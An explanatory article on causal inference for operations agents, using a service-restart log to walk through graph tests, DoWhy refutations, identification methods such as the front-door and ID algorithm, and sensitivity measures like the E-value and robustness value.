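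In the mediator graph, the roster affects restarts and restarts affect severity. Suppose one team restarts the service in 70% of its incidents and the other in 30%. In the log, 80% of restarted incidents were mild, compared with 20% of the others, so the first team's incidents should be 62% mild and the second team's 38%. If the confounder graph is right, both figures should be close to 50%, and with 500 incidents per team, a 24-point gap would almost never occur by chance.

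The hidden cause could be a senior colleague who encourages restarts and also fixes things by other means. This adds the path roster → restart ← colleague → recovery. Holding restart fixed opens this path, and the analyst can't close it because the log has no column for the colleague.

Suppose the colleague is there for half of the severe incidents. Team A restarts the service in a fifth of its severe incidents, whether or not the colleague is there. Team B restarts it in two fifths of its severe incidents when the colleague is there, and never otherwise. After a restart, 50% of severe incidents recover if the colleague is there and 10% if not. Team A's restarts then succeed 30% of the time and team B's 50%, although both teams restart the service in the same way. The combined success rate is the 40% in the log.

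A failed test does not show which arrow is wrong. If managers put the stronger team on nights when severe incidents are common, roster and severity will be associated even though the three original arrows are correct. *DMCD* allows for this by treating failed tests as signals for revising the graph, without requiring the graph to pass every test.

### Different arrows, same independences

When a graph passes every test, every Markov equivalent graph passes too, so the tests can't distinguish between them. Averin and colleagues state that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

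*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two procedures that these tests cannot distinguish. In the first, a fair coin toss sets X, X is copied to Z with a one in ten chance of error, and Z is copied to Y with the same chance of error. In the second, the coin toss sets Y, which is copied to Z and then from Z to X, with the same chance of error each time. Both procedures produce the same frequencies for every combination of X, Y and Z, and in both, X and Y are independent given Z. But if someone sets X to 1, Y will be 1 in 82% of cases under the first procedure and 50% under the second.

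PC leaves such directions open, and Zheng and colleagues warn that people easily read more into its output than it supports.

A wrong graph can also pass if two effects cancel, which violates faithfulness. In an example from Averin and colleagues, X affects Z both directly and through Y. If each unit of X adds 2 to Y and each unit of Y adds 3 to Z, the indirect effect of X on Z is 6. A direct effect of −6 cancels it, so X and Z are unrelated in the data. The graph X → Y ← Z omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the one from Y to Z, but it passes because it implies exactly that independence.

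Such cancellation is most likely in systems built to hold something steady. Heavy traffic slows a web service but also triggers extra servers that speed it up again, so a well-tuned service may show no link between traffic and speed.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) points out that cancellation cannot make a correct graph fail when a given graph is tested, because it only adds independences to the data. It can, however, help a wrong graph pass.

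### How reliable the independence tests are

All this assumes that the statistical tests give the right answer. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can guarantee this without further assumptions when the variable held fixed is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects a true independence at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution the data come from, it will also reject a false independence at most 5% of the time. It therefore detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however long the log.

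Suppose the log gave severity as an exact error rate. Hardly any two incidents would have the same rate, so the analyst could only compare incidents of nearly equal severity. Even the small difference between 4.71% and 4.72% could then explain any association between operators' behaviour and recovery, unless something limits how sharply the two can change with the error rate. The theorem does not apply when severity is recorded only as "mild" or "severe", because the analyst can then run an ordinary independence test within each level.

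Splitting the error rate into "mild" and "severe" categories does not solve the problem because, as Averin and colleagues note, it changes the hypothesis being tested. Error rates still vary among incidents labelled "mild", so the path through severity stays partly open. Roster and recovery may then be associated even if the graph is correct.

Shah and Peters instead propose predicting each of the two variables from the ones held fixed and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of rows. The analyst must therefore know enough about the system to choose a suitable prediction method. If an agent runs the test automatically, its record should include the prediction method it chose.

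A test on a short log can miss a real fault. In the senior colleague example, each team had 50 severe incidents with a restart. With that many incidents, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the gap between 30% and 50% only about half the time. Tests also lose power as the analyst holds more variables fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so a log of 1,000 incidents averages less than one incident per combination.

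Large graphs have the opposite problem, because they imply so many independences. Suppose a graph implies 40 of them and the analyst tests each at the 5% level. A correct graph will fail two on average. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

An agent that discarded every graph with a failed test would discard most of the correct ones. Testing each independence at the 0.125% level lowers the share of correct graphs discarded from 87% to about 5%. But at that level, the test would detect the senior colleague only about one time in nine.

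### Comparing the graph with shuffled copies

Real data can produce many more failures than the 5% expected by chance when testing at the 5% level. Eulig and colleagues ran such tests on three datasets whose causal graphs are more or less agreed. The tests rejected 8% of the independences implied by the graph for signalling proteins in human cells, 50% for the fuel consumption of cars, and 22% for response times in a cloud application with 39 interacting components, the dataset closest to the restart case. Hidden causes, badly calibrated tests and errors in the graphs could all contribute.

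They therefore ask whether a graph fails fewer tests than it would if its arrows had nothing to do with the data:

1. List the independences that the graph implies between each variable and its non-effects, holding its direct causes fixed.
2. Test each one and count the failures.
3. Shuffle the variable names, keep the arrows where they are, and count again.
4. Repeat many times, and work out what share of the shuffled graphs had as few failures as the original, or fewer.

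If that share is above 5%, the test rejects the graph. A shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so a badly calibrated independence test should affect both graphs about equally.

To check whether the graph could fail the test, Eulig and colleagues count how many of the shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the original before running it. All six shuffled versions of the three-variable restart graph are equivalent, so the test can't falsify it. With the roster, there are 24 ways to assign the names, and only the original assignment gives an equivalent graph. That is 4.2% of the assignments, so the graph is only just falsifiable at the 5% level.

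With only 24 assignments, one can work out the results by hand, assuming that every independence test gives the correct answer. If the confounder graph is true, it fails no tests and each of the other 23 assignments fails at least one, so it passes at 4.2% (1 of 24). If the mediator graph is true, 8 of the 24 assignments, including the confounder graph itself, do at least as well as the confounder graph, which is 33%. If the senior colleague is a hidden cause, 4 of the 24 do, or 17%. The test would correctly reject the confounder graph in these last two cases. But if the log is too short for the tests to detect the colleague's influence, the confounder graph passes.

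Eulig and colleagues also tried the test on imperfect graphs from simulated experts, who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. With simulated data, the true graph passed even at the stricter 1% level, while graphs from experts who knew 60% of the variables or fewer typically failed. On the three real datasets, the accepted graphs passed at 5%, while those from experts who knew 80% or fewer typically failed.

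The paper describes a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)". It reports that many graphs fail, though it acknowledges that beating shuffled copies may seem like a low bar. On the protein data, two of the three discovery algorithms tested produced graphs that were not significantly better than shuffled ones.

The fuel consumption graph still passed despite failing the tests for half of its implied independences. One of the warnings Casadei and colleagues give their language model is that a graph can do better than random graphs and still be too inconsistent with the data to rely on. For a decision about restarting, it matters a great deal which tests failed. A graph with 40 implied independences could pass overall and still fail the test of independence between roster and recovery, the one that would reveal the senior colleague.

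Passing a test also means less if the same test helped shape the graph. Eulig and colleagues caution that only independences that a discovery algorithm did not use, directly or indirectly, can support the graph it produces. The same concern applies to CausalFusion, which revises its graph after seeing test results. An agent could avoid the problem by setting aside part of the log before drafting the graph and using that part only for a final test.

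### What the DoWhy checks can catch

Eulig and colleagues' test is available in DoWhy, a widely used open-source Python library for causal analysis. PyWhy's *Introduction to DoWhy* separates tests of the graph from "estimate refutations", which check the calculated effect. Several refutations change the data in a way that should produce a known result. The 2021 paper *DoWhy*, by Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, describes the full set, and four of them are easy to work out for the restart log.

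| Change to the data | Effect under the confounder graph | Effect under the mediator graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.5 points | +18 points |
| Replace the restart column with random values | About 0 | About 0 |
| Replace the recovery column with random values | About 0 | About 0 |
| Adjust for an extra column of random values | About −7.5 | About +18 |
| Drop a random fifth of the rows | About −7.5 | About +18 |

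Both graphs pass all four checks, although at most one of them can be right. If an analysis still found an effect after random values replaced the restart column, it would have a serious fault, perhaps a programming error. If the estimate jumped when a fifth of the rows were removed, it would depend too heavily on a few incidents. Passing the checks makes such faults less likely, but it is hardly evidence that severity is a confounder.

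Sharma and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with simulated data in which a treatment has a true effect of 10, entirely through a mediator. An analyst who mistakes the mediator for a confounder gets an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and nothing in the data reveals the error. They say that no one can fully verify causal assumptions, and that the checks only filter out analyses that fail some necessary condition.

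Teaching material can make passing these checks look more impressive than it is. In *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy*, Mendez uses simulated data with a true effect of 1.0. The estimated effect is −0.00003 with a placebo treatment, 1.005 with a random extra cause added, and 0.999 on an 80% subset of the data. Mendez adds that the checks stress-test the estimate but cannot prove the assumptions behind it.

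The library can also run the same analysis with several graphs, which would be more informative here. An overseer who saw −7.5 from one graph and +18 from the other would know to check when the software records severity.

### Why observation is not enough, and what an experiment adds

Better tests and longer logs would not remove the need for assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing corresponds to P(Y | T) and doing to P(Y | do(T)). Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether an incident that ended after a restart would have ended without one.

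The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not settle every question in the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but gives different effects for some action.

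We can build such a model by letting a single hidden variable determine everything. The variable is like a card drawn at random from a deck of 1,000, each printed with the roster, severity, action and outcome of one incident from the log. Random draws reproduce every frequency in the log, so every independence test gives the same result as before. But restarting has no effect in this model. Changing the action on a card would leave the printed outcome the same, so 67% of incidents would recover whichever action was taken.

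Nobody would believe that a web service works like this, but the log fits the deck perfectly, so the reason for rejecting the deck has to come from knowledge of web services. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, that statistical evidence cannot verify, even in principle, assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions in general. This remains true even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

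An experiment avoids the difficulty because it collects data about interventions. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to restart, the coin replaces the equation that normally determines the action. The severity of the incident, the team on duty and the senior colleague then have no influence on which incidents get a restart. Apart from luck, any difference in recovery between incidents with and without a restart must come from the restarts.

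For this experiment, the confounder graph predicts recovery in 62.5% of restarted incidents and 70% of the others, the mediator graph predicts 76% and 58%, and the deck-of-cards model predicts 67% for both.

Recorded severity would distinguish the first two graphs soonest. In 100 incidents with 50 restarts, the mediator graph predicts about 40 mild incidents in the restarted group and 10 in the other, while the confounder graph predicts about 25 in each. Measuring a small effect takes much longer. If restarting lowers the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points, an experiment needs around 1,240 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the 5% significance level. The whole log contains fewer incidents than that, and half of the incidents in the experiment would get the worse action.

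Experiments can also reveal the rest of the graph, though this again requires some of the earlier assumptions. Ibeling and Icard cite the known result that experimental data always identify a model's structure if there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds.

No experiment can answer every question about what would have happened under a different action. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which half of patients survive with or without a treatment. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In another, it saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have survived. A trial would give the same results under both models. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first model and survived without it under the second. Similarly, a coin-toss experiment could show that restarts do harm on average, but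 an investigator would need further assumptions to establish that a particular restart caused a particular outage.

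## When an effect can be computed at all: the identification assumptions

An agent can rarely randomize its actions over hundreds of incidents before it has to make a decision. Usually it has a log and a graph that has survived testing, and it must check whether the two together determine the effect before estimating it. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if every model that fits the graph and reproduces the observed frequencies gives the same value for it. If two such models give different values, the effect is not identifiable.

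An effect is either identifiable or not, and more rows of the same data cannot change that. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose only measure of quality is the score that a language model assigns to each response. If those scores are biased towards long responses and nobody has collected unbiased human ratings, the effect of a design change on users is not identifiable. Scoring more responses would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the effect on the model's scores rather than on users.

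### Three routes from a log to an effect

The adjustment formula, which gave −7.5 points for restarts, is the back-door route. The variables it holds fixed must meet the back-door criterion, but they need not be common causes. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) show in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that blocking each path into the action at any one point is enough. If the senior colleague influences restarts only by posting a recommendation in the incident chat, the agent can adjust for the recommendation without a record of the colleague.

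Without that record, the path stays open and the effect can't be computed this way. Developers face the same problem with routers, which send each query to one of several language models. A router that sends the hard queries to the larger model can make that model look worse than the smaller one. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough to remove this bias.

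The front-door route works even with an unmeasured confounder, as long as the log records how the action takes effect. A second service has a log with the same totals as the first but no severity column. Restarts help this service only by freeing memory, and the log records whether memory was free afterwards.

| | Memory freed | Memory not freed |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) | 60 of 100 recovered (60%) |
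| Left alone | 74 of 100 recovered (74%) | 216 of 400 recovered (54%) |

With M for memory, Pearl's formula is

P(Y | do(t)) = Σm P(m | t) · Σt′ P(Y | m, t′) · P(t′)

The inner sum is the effect of memory on recovery, adjusted for whether anyone restarted the service. Half the incidents had a restart, so freeing memory gives (80% + 74%) / 2 = 77% recovery, and not freeing it gives 57%. The outer sum brings in the effect of restarts on memory, which they free 80% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise:

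Restart: 0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 57% = 73%

Leave alone: 0.2 × 77% + 0.8 × 57% = 61%

Restarting therefore helps by 12 points. The raw comparison gives 18, and the unmeasured confounder accounts for the other 6.

Pearl's conditions are that the mediator carries the whole effect, that nothing confounds the action with the mediator, and that adjusting for the action removes all confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the first condition fails because a restart also empties a cache, which by itself lowers the chance of recovery by 15 points. The true effect is then −3 points, but the formula still returns +12.

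Few real problems meet these conditions. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) says the front-door criterion is rarely applied in empirical research and virtually absent from the social sciences. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) recounts one medical application, in which mobile stroke units are sent to patients and the mediator is the time until clot-dissolving treatment. Software logs record more intermediate steps than most hospital files do, but a restart changes so many things at once that a single mediator will probably seldom carry all of the restart's effect.

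The third route uses an instrumental variable, something that shifts the action and has no other connection to the outcome. The duty roster could be one. Go back to the first service and suppose that one team restarts it in 70% of incidents and the other in 30%. If 65.5% of the first team's incidents recover and 68.5% of the second team's, the effect is the difference in recovery divided by the difference in restarts:

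(65.5% − 68.5%) / (70% − 30%) = −7.5 points

This estimate matches the one from the adjustment formula without using the severity column. It is valid only if the roster is associated with restarts, affects recovery only through them, and is independent of every unmeasured confounder. According to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, data can confirm only the first of these conditions. Suppose the first team is also better at other repairs, which adds 5 points to its recovery rate. Its recovery rate is then 2 points higher than the other team's, and the estimate becomes +5.

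The three conditions alone give only a range for the effect, usually too wide to be useful. Getting a single number requires a further assumption. *Instrumental Variables in Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (2026) assumes that the confounder has an additive effect on the outcome. A common alternative is monotonicity, meaning here that the second team never restarts the service in an incident where the first team would have left it alone. Under monotonicity, the ratio is the average effect among "compliers", the incidents in which the choice of team decides whether a restart happens. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* reports that some investigators object to estimating this effect because nobody can tell which cases are compliers. An agent deciding about the current incident would therefore not know whether the estimate applies to it.

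### What the ID algorithm adds

Many graphs fit none of these patterns, and until the 2000s someone had to work out each one by hand. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, gave an exact graphical condition for when the observed data determine an effect, and an algorithm that computes the effect whenever the condition holds. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, sets out the modern version, in which two-headed arrows stand for unmeasured confounding:

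1. Keep the outcome and every variable that affects it by a path that avoids the action.
2. Sort these variables into groups, putting two in the same group if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them.
3. For each group, try to fix all the variables outside it, one at a time. The algorithm may fix a variable only if none of its effects is also connected to it by a chain of two-headed arrows. After fixing a variable, delete the arrows into it.
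4. If this succeeds for every group, combine the results into a formula. If it gets stuck on any group, the effect is not identifiable.

In the second service's graph, step 1 keeps memory and recovery, and each forms its own group. For the memory group, the algorithm first fixes recovery. This deletes the two-headed arrow between recovery and restart, so the algorithm can then fix restart. For the recovery group, it first fixes memory. This deletes the arrow from restart to memory, so restart no longer affects anything and the algorithm can fix it too. Multiplying the two pieces gives the front-door formula.

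Without the memory column, the graph has an arrow directly from restart to recovery and a two-headed arrow between them. Because restart both affects recovery and shares a hidden cause with it, the algorithm stops immediately and reports failure.

The algorithm requires no judgement, so a language model that helped draft the graph is not needed for this step. Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, and a deletion cannot block a later step, so the program never has to go back and try another order. Its running time is a low-order polynomial in the size of the graph. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) describes a free software implementation. Shpitser's paper corrects a corollary in the 2006 paper about when the algorithm fails, but the algorithm itself is correct.

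Rovai implements only the back-door and front-door checks in CIVeX, so it can refuse an action whose effect the full algorithm could have computed, which makes it less useful but no less safe. When the full algorithm returns "no", no formula for the effect exists without further assumptions. It returns "no" for the roster graph, even though the instrument gave a number, because the graph's arrows can't represent monotonicity.

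The algorithm's "yes" depends on the graph it is given. It answers "yes" for both the confounder graph and the mediator graph, but the resulting formulas give −7.5 and +18, respectively. Leaving out an arrow can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, because a graph with fewer arrows allows fewer models that could disagree about the effect. An agent that overlooks a confounder will therefore get permission to act more easily than one that includes it in the graph.

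When an effect is not identifiable, software can suggest what to record next. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) searches a graph for any single arrow whose underlying variables, if measured, would make the effect identifiable. For a restart with an unmeasured confounder, one can either record the common causes and use back-door adjustment or record the mediators and use front-door adjustment. The new variables must have no unmeasured confounding of their own. Sometimes no single addition is enough, for instance if the action works through two separate mediators and each shares its own hidden cause with the action.

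*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for keeping identification separate from estimation. The researchers built simulated worlds in which there were several ways to identify the same effect, and gave the estimator only the variables needed for one of them at a time. No "causal foundation model" (a network pre-trained to estimate effects directly from data) did best on every set of variables. An ordinary prediction model combined with the explicit formula for each way of identifying the effect was competitive with these networks and beat several of them.

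### How adjusting for more variables does harm

A cautious agent might adjust for every column in the log, just to be safe. Suppose an action T lowers an outcome Y by 1 directly but raises a mediator M by 2, and each unit of M raises Y by 1:

M = 2T + noise

Y = −T + M + noise

The total effect is −1 + 2 × 1 = +1. Among cases with equal M, only the direct effect is left, so adjusting for M gives −1 and the gate blocks a useful action. Adjusting for an imperfect reading of the mediator also biases the estimate, but by less. If the error in the reading varies as much as M does among cases with the same action, the estimate is 0.

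Adjusting for a collider can make an action appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a coin flip decides whether somebody restarts a service, and restarts don't affect recovery. Half of all incidents involve a disk fault, which always prevents recovery, and the rest recover. An alert goes off if somebody restarts the service or the disk is faulty. Among incidents with an alert, half of those with a restart have a faulty disk, so 50% recover. Those without a restart all have a faulty disk, because only the fault could have triggered the alert, so none recover. Adjusting for the alert therefore makes restarts appear to raise the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

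Both mistakes involve variables that the action affects, but adjusting for a variable set before the action can also bias the estimate, as the priority label showed. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl also describe "bias amplification", which occurs when an analyst adjusts for a variable like the duty roster while a confounder remains unmeasured. In a linear model where the roster explains half the variation in restarts, adjusting for it doubles the bias from the confounder. Some variables that the action affects introduce no bias when held fixed, but the back-door criterion excludes every variable that the action affects, including these. If the graph is right, though, adjusting for any set that meets the criterion gives the correct effect.

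### Conditions that no arrow represents

Even when the graph is correct and the ID algorithm returns "yes", several assumptions are still needed. One is that the action is well defined, which was already doubtful for the "restarted" column, since it could mean one server or all of them. Agents that work in many steps add a further difficulty, because the effect of one action can depend on what happens at later steps. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of having someone review an agent's request to cancel a customer's order. The effect of this review depends on whether the agent's later requests are also reviewed, so the paper defines separate effects for when later reviews happen at random and when there are none. It also defines the effect of a policy of reviewing every cancellation. The effects of single reviews do not generally add up to the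 effect of this policy, because an early review can change which requests the agent makes afterwards.

Positivity requires that every kind of case had some chance of each action. Human operators are inconsistent enough to meet this requirement, but a script may not be. If a script restarts the service in every mild incident and no severe one, the log contains no restarted severe incidents, so the recovery rate that the adjustment formula needs for them is 0/0, which is undefined. The ID algorithm does not detect this problem, because Pearl's definition of identifiability covers only data in which every combination can occur. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) faces the same problem in separating the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia. The researchers could not adjust for a variable they had measured, so it played much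 the same role as an unmeasured confounder.

Sawarni and colleagues get around the problem by tossing a fair coin at each eligible step of an agent's run, so that both options always have a known chance of being chosen. On τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service test, they estimated that reviewing tool calls improved the success rate for several kinds of order handling. On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved. Policies are still hard to evaluate over long runs, because if a run has ten decision points, only one run in 1,024 will match a given policy at all of them. The researchers rely on extra modelling assumptions to make up for having so few matching runs.

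The columns also have to be accurate. Suppose a language model fills in the severity field from the text of each ticket and mislabels a fifth of the mild incidents and a fifth of the severe ones, regardless of the action or the outcome. With these labels, the adjustment formula gives a restart effect of about +11 points instead of −7.5, which reverses the decision. This happens because each recorded severity level still mixes mild and severe incidents, and restarts were more common among the mild ones.

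Selection causes a similar problem when the outcome affects which cases are logged, as it did when the company kept only the incidents it thought worth writing up. Agent logs are prone to this because a run that crashes or times out may never be scored. Frauen and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that developers often have labels for only some prompts and outputs.

### Agents that affect one another and their own logs

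The usual formulas assume no interference, meaning that an action in one case does not alter the outcome in another. Rovai lists this among the conditions for CIVeX's guarantee, but it easily fails when cases share a system. Suppose many agents submit jobs to one queue and each can move its own job to the front. The log correctly shows that jobs finish sooner when moved, and an experiment that moved jobs at random would give the same result. But every job that moves up pushes others back, so if all the agents do it, nobody gains, even though each agent's calculation in favour of moving its own job could be sound.

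Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe the same effect in online marketplaces, where a promotion may just draw customers away from properties without one. They write that interference is typically impossible to handle without some assumption about its structure, and that each application needs its own assumption. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had this problem in a study of 243 people who negotiated in small groups and could hand their decisions to an AI delegate. Its estimate of how delegating affects the person who delegates also includes the effect of other group members' delegating, and the study could not separate the two.

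An experimenter on a platform that mixes humans and bots may not know which accounts are human. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, show how to recover a treatment's effect on humans without identifying them or mapping who interacts with whom. They compare large groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how many received the treatment. The method worked on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots. It requires a reliable probability that each account is human, and it assumes a specific mathematical form for how accounts influence one another.

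The effect must also transfer from the logged setting to the present one. *Challenges in Statistics* gives the example of thalidomide, a sleeping drug that caused birth defects when doctors prescribed it to pregnant women. If the difference between settings is known, the agent may be able to correct for it. For example, if 90% of a new service's incidents are mild, the agent can reweight the two effects in the restart table and get 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5 points. This assumes that the recovery rates within each severity level are the same in both services, which someone who knows both would have to judge.

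Most research on transfer takes the new setting as fixed. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a language model in use changes its own setting, because its responses affect what users ask next and how they ask it. An operations agent can do the same to a server. Suppose restarts also clear a slow memory leak, which makes later incidents milder. The agent calculates −7.5 points and stops restarting the service. The leak builds up until 80% of incidents are severe, and recovery without restarts is now

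0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

compared with 67% in the old log. Restarting during the current incident would give only 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 40% = 49%, so the gate keeps refusing. Every refusal is right for the incident at hand, yet the service recovers less often than it did before the agent took over.

To detect this, the experimenter would have to assign each server to one of the two policies, or switch a server between policies in periods long enough for the leak to build up and clear. Randomizing individual incidents would not work, because incidents handled with and without a restart would share the same leaking server.

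## Causes that nobody measured

Suppose the restart log has no severity column, and nothing else in it lets the agent estimate the effect of restarting in another way. The agent sees that 76% of the restarted incidents recovered, 18 points more than the 58% of the others. A carefully drawn graph would include a two-headed arrow between restart and recovery to represent the unmeasured severity, so the ID algorithm returns "no", meaning that the effect can't be determined from this log.

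A system that refused to act whenever an unmeasured confounder was possible would hardly ever act, because people nearly always base their decisions partly on things that no log records. Statisticians have several ways to work out how much a missing cause could matter, but most of them require knowledge that the log can't provide.

### How a missing cause biases an estimate

When effects are linear, the bias from leaving out a cause is a simple product:

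bias = (effect of the hidden cause on the outcome) × (difference in the hidden cause between the two groups)

The original table gives both terms for severity. Mild incidents recovered more often than severe ones, by 45 points after a restart and by 40 points without one, which averages 42.5. They made up 80% of the restarted incidents and 20% of the others, a difference of 0.6. So the bias is

42.5 × 0.6 = 25.5 points

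Adding this to the true effect of −7.5 gives the +18 in the log. If operators had ignored severity, or if severity had made no difference to recovery, one of the two terms would have been zero and the raw comparison would have given the true effect.

Neither term depends on the number of rows in the log. The 95% interval for the raw difference runs from about 12 to 24 points with 1,000 incidents, and from 17.4 to 18.6 with 100,000 incidents collected in the same way. The longer log makes the agent more certain of a benefit that doesn't exist, and in both cases the restart would pass a rule that requires a cautious estimate above zero.

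Without the severity column, the agent can't calculate either term. But an engineer may be able to estimate both roughly and check whether their product could plausibly be 18 points or more. An effect of 30 points and a difference of 0.6 would cancel the whole apparent benefit.

### Bounds without assumptions

An agent that assumes nothing about hidden causes can still rule some effects out. Each incident has a known outcome under the action somebody took and an unknown outcome under the other action. Of the 1,000 incidents, 380 had a restart and recovered. The 500 that operators left alone might all have failed after a restart, or all recovered. Restarting the service every time would therefore have led to recovery in somewhere between 38% and 88% of incidents. By the same reasoning, never restarting it would have led to recovery in 29% to 79%. The lowest and highest possible effects are

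38 − 79 = −41 points

88 − 29 = +59 points

This range includes the true effect of −7.5, but it also includes zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however long the log is, so bounds like these can never establish that an action helps.

Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose an engineer is confident that operators tended to restart incidents that were more likely to recover anyway. Then at most 76% of incidents would recover if all were restarted, and at least 58% would recover if none were. The effect is therefore at most +18, the figure from the raw comparison. The log is equally consistent with the assumption that a restart never prevents a recovery, but that assumption gives a range of 0 to +59, which looks encouraging but excludes the true effect.

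Statisticians call this approach partial identification. Frauen and colleagues suggest exploring it for language-model routers.

### The E-value

The effect would equal the lower bound of −41 points only if every incident that operators left alone would have failed after a restart and every incident they restarted would have recovered without one. A service that behaved this way would be very strange. The E-value instead measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole result.

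*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) traces sensitivity analysis to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and some other factor is entirely responsible, that factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, so Cornfield and colleagues argued that confounding alone could not explain the association.

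Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017. It uses two ratios. One, *a*, is how many times more common the hidden cause is in one group than in the other. The other, *b*, is how many times more likely the outcome is when the hidden cause is present. Together they can inflate an observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which this factor equals the observed risk ratio, RR, when *a* and *b* are the same. Solving for it gives

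E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the restart log, RR is 76/58, or 1.31, so the E-value is about 1.95. A hidden cause with both ratios below 1.95 could not explain away the whole apparent benefit. Severity exceeds 1.95 on both ratios, since mild incidents are 4 times as common among restarted incidents as among the others, and up to 2.1 times as likely to recover as severe ones. Severity could reduce the RR from 1.31 to as little as 0.79. Adjusting for severity gives 62.5/70, or 0.89, which reverses the result.

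An E-value is unreliable as a pass mark. A hidden cause with one ratio below 1.95 can still explain the whole difference in recovery if its other ratio is high enough. If its ratio for the action is 4, a ratio of 1.46 for recovery is enough. The E-value also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. Counting failures instead of recoveries gives rates of 42% and 24%, a ratio of 1.75 and an E-value of 2.90. A gate that approved anything above 2.5 would refuse the restart if the analyst counted recoveries and allow it if the analyst counted failures.

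The formula also needs a ratio above 1, so analysts have to invert smaller ones first. Xiang and colleagues print the formula with an absolute value but no inversion. For a ratio of 0.94, that version would give 1.18, whereas the correct value, which appears in their table, is 1.32. An overseer reviewing an approved tool should check how it handles ratios below 1.

Even with a correct E-value, the agent learns only how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the estimated effect. Someone who knows the service has to judge whether such a cause is likely to exist. Here that person would only need to know that operators mostly restart the service during mild incidents, which usually clear up anyway.

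### The robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's robustness value answers a similar question for regression, in terms of explained variation. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the action and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. If R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the action accounts for after adjustment, then

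f² = R² / (1 − R²)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the restart log, R² is 3.7%, which gives a robustness value of 17.7%. Severity explains 36% of the variation in restarts and 13.6% of the remaining variation in recovery. Severity still reverses the estimate, even though 13.6% is below the robustness value, because 36% is so far above it. A hidden cause is certain to leave the estimate's sign unchanged only if both of its percentages are below the robustness value.

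Analysts often judge whether 17.7% is a lot by comparing it with the variables they did measure. If even the strongest of these explains far less, they conclude that a hidden cause is unlikely to explain that much. This assumes that the missing variables are no stronger than the recorded ones. Analysts can't confirm that from the log, and in the restart example the missing variable is the most important one.

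*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) shows how misleading a robustness value can be. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of one group of computers, while users in a similar group could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects from the second group and compared those estimates with the experimental results.

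| Outcome | Estimate from users' own choices | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| General performance measure | Matched the experiment | 1.3% |
| Measure the feature was meant to change | A 54% decline, against 43% in the experiment | 74.8% |

The robustness value made the correct estimate look fragile and the biased one look very secure, because it measures how hard it would be to bring an estimate to zero. A large estimate is hard to bring to zero even when it is wrong by a quarter. The biased estimate was safe to rely on for anyone who only needed to know whether the feature had an effect.

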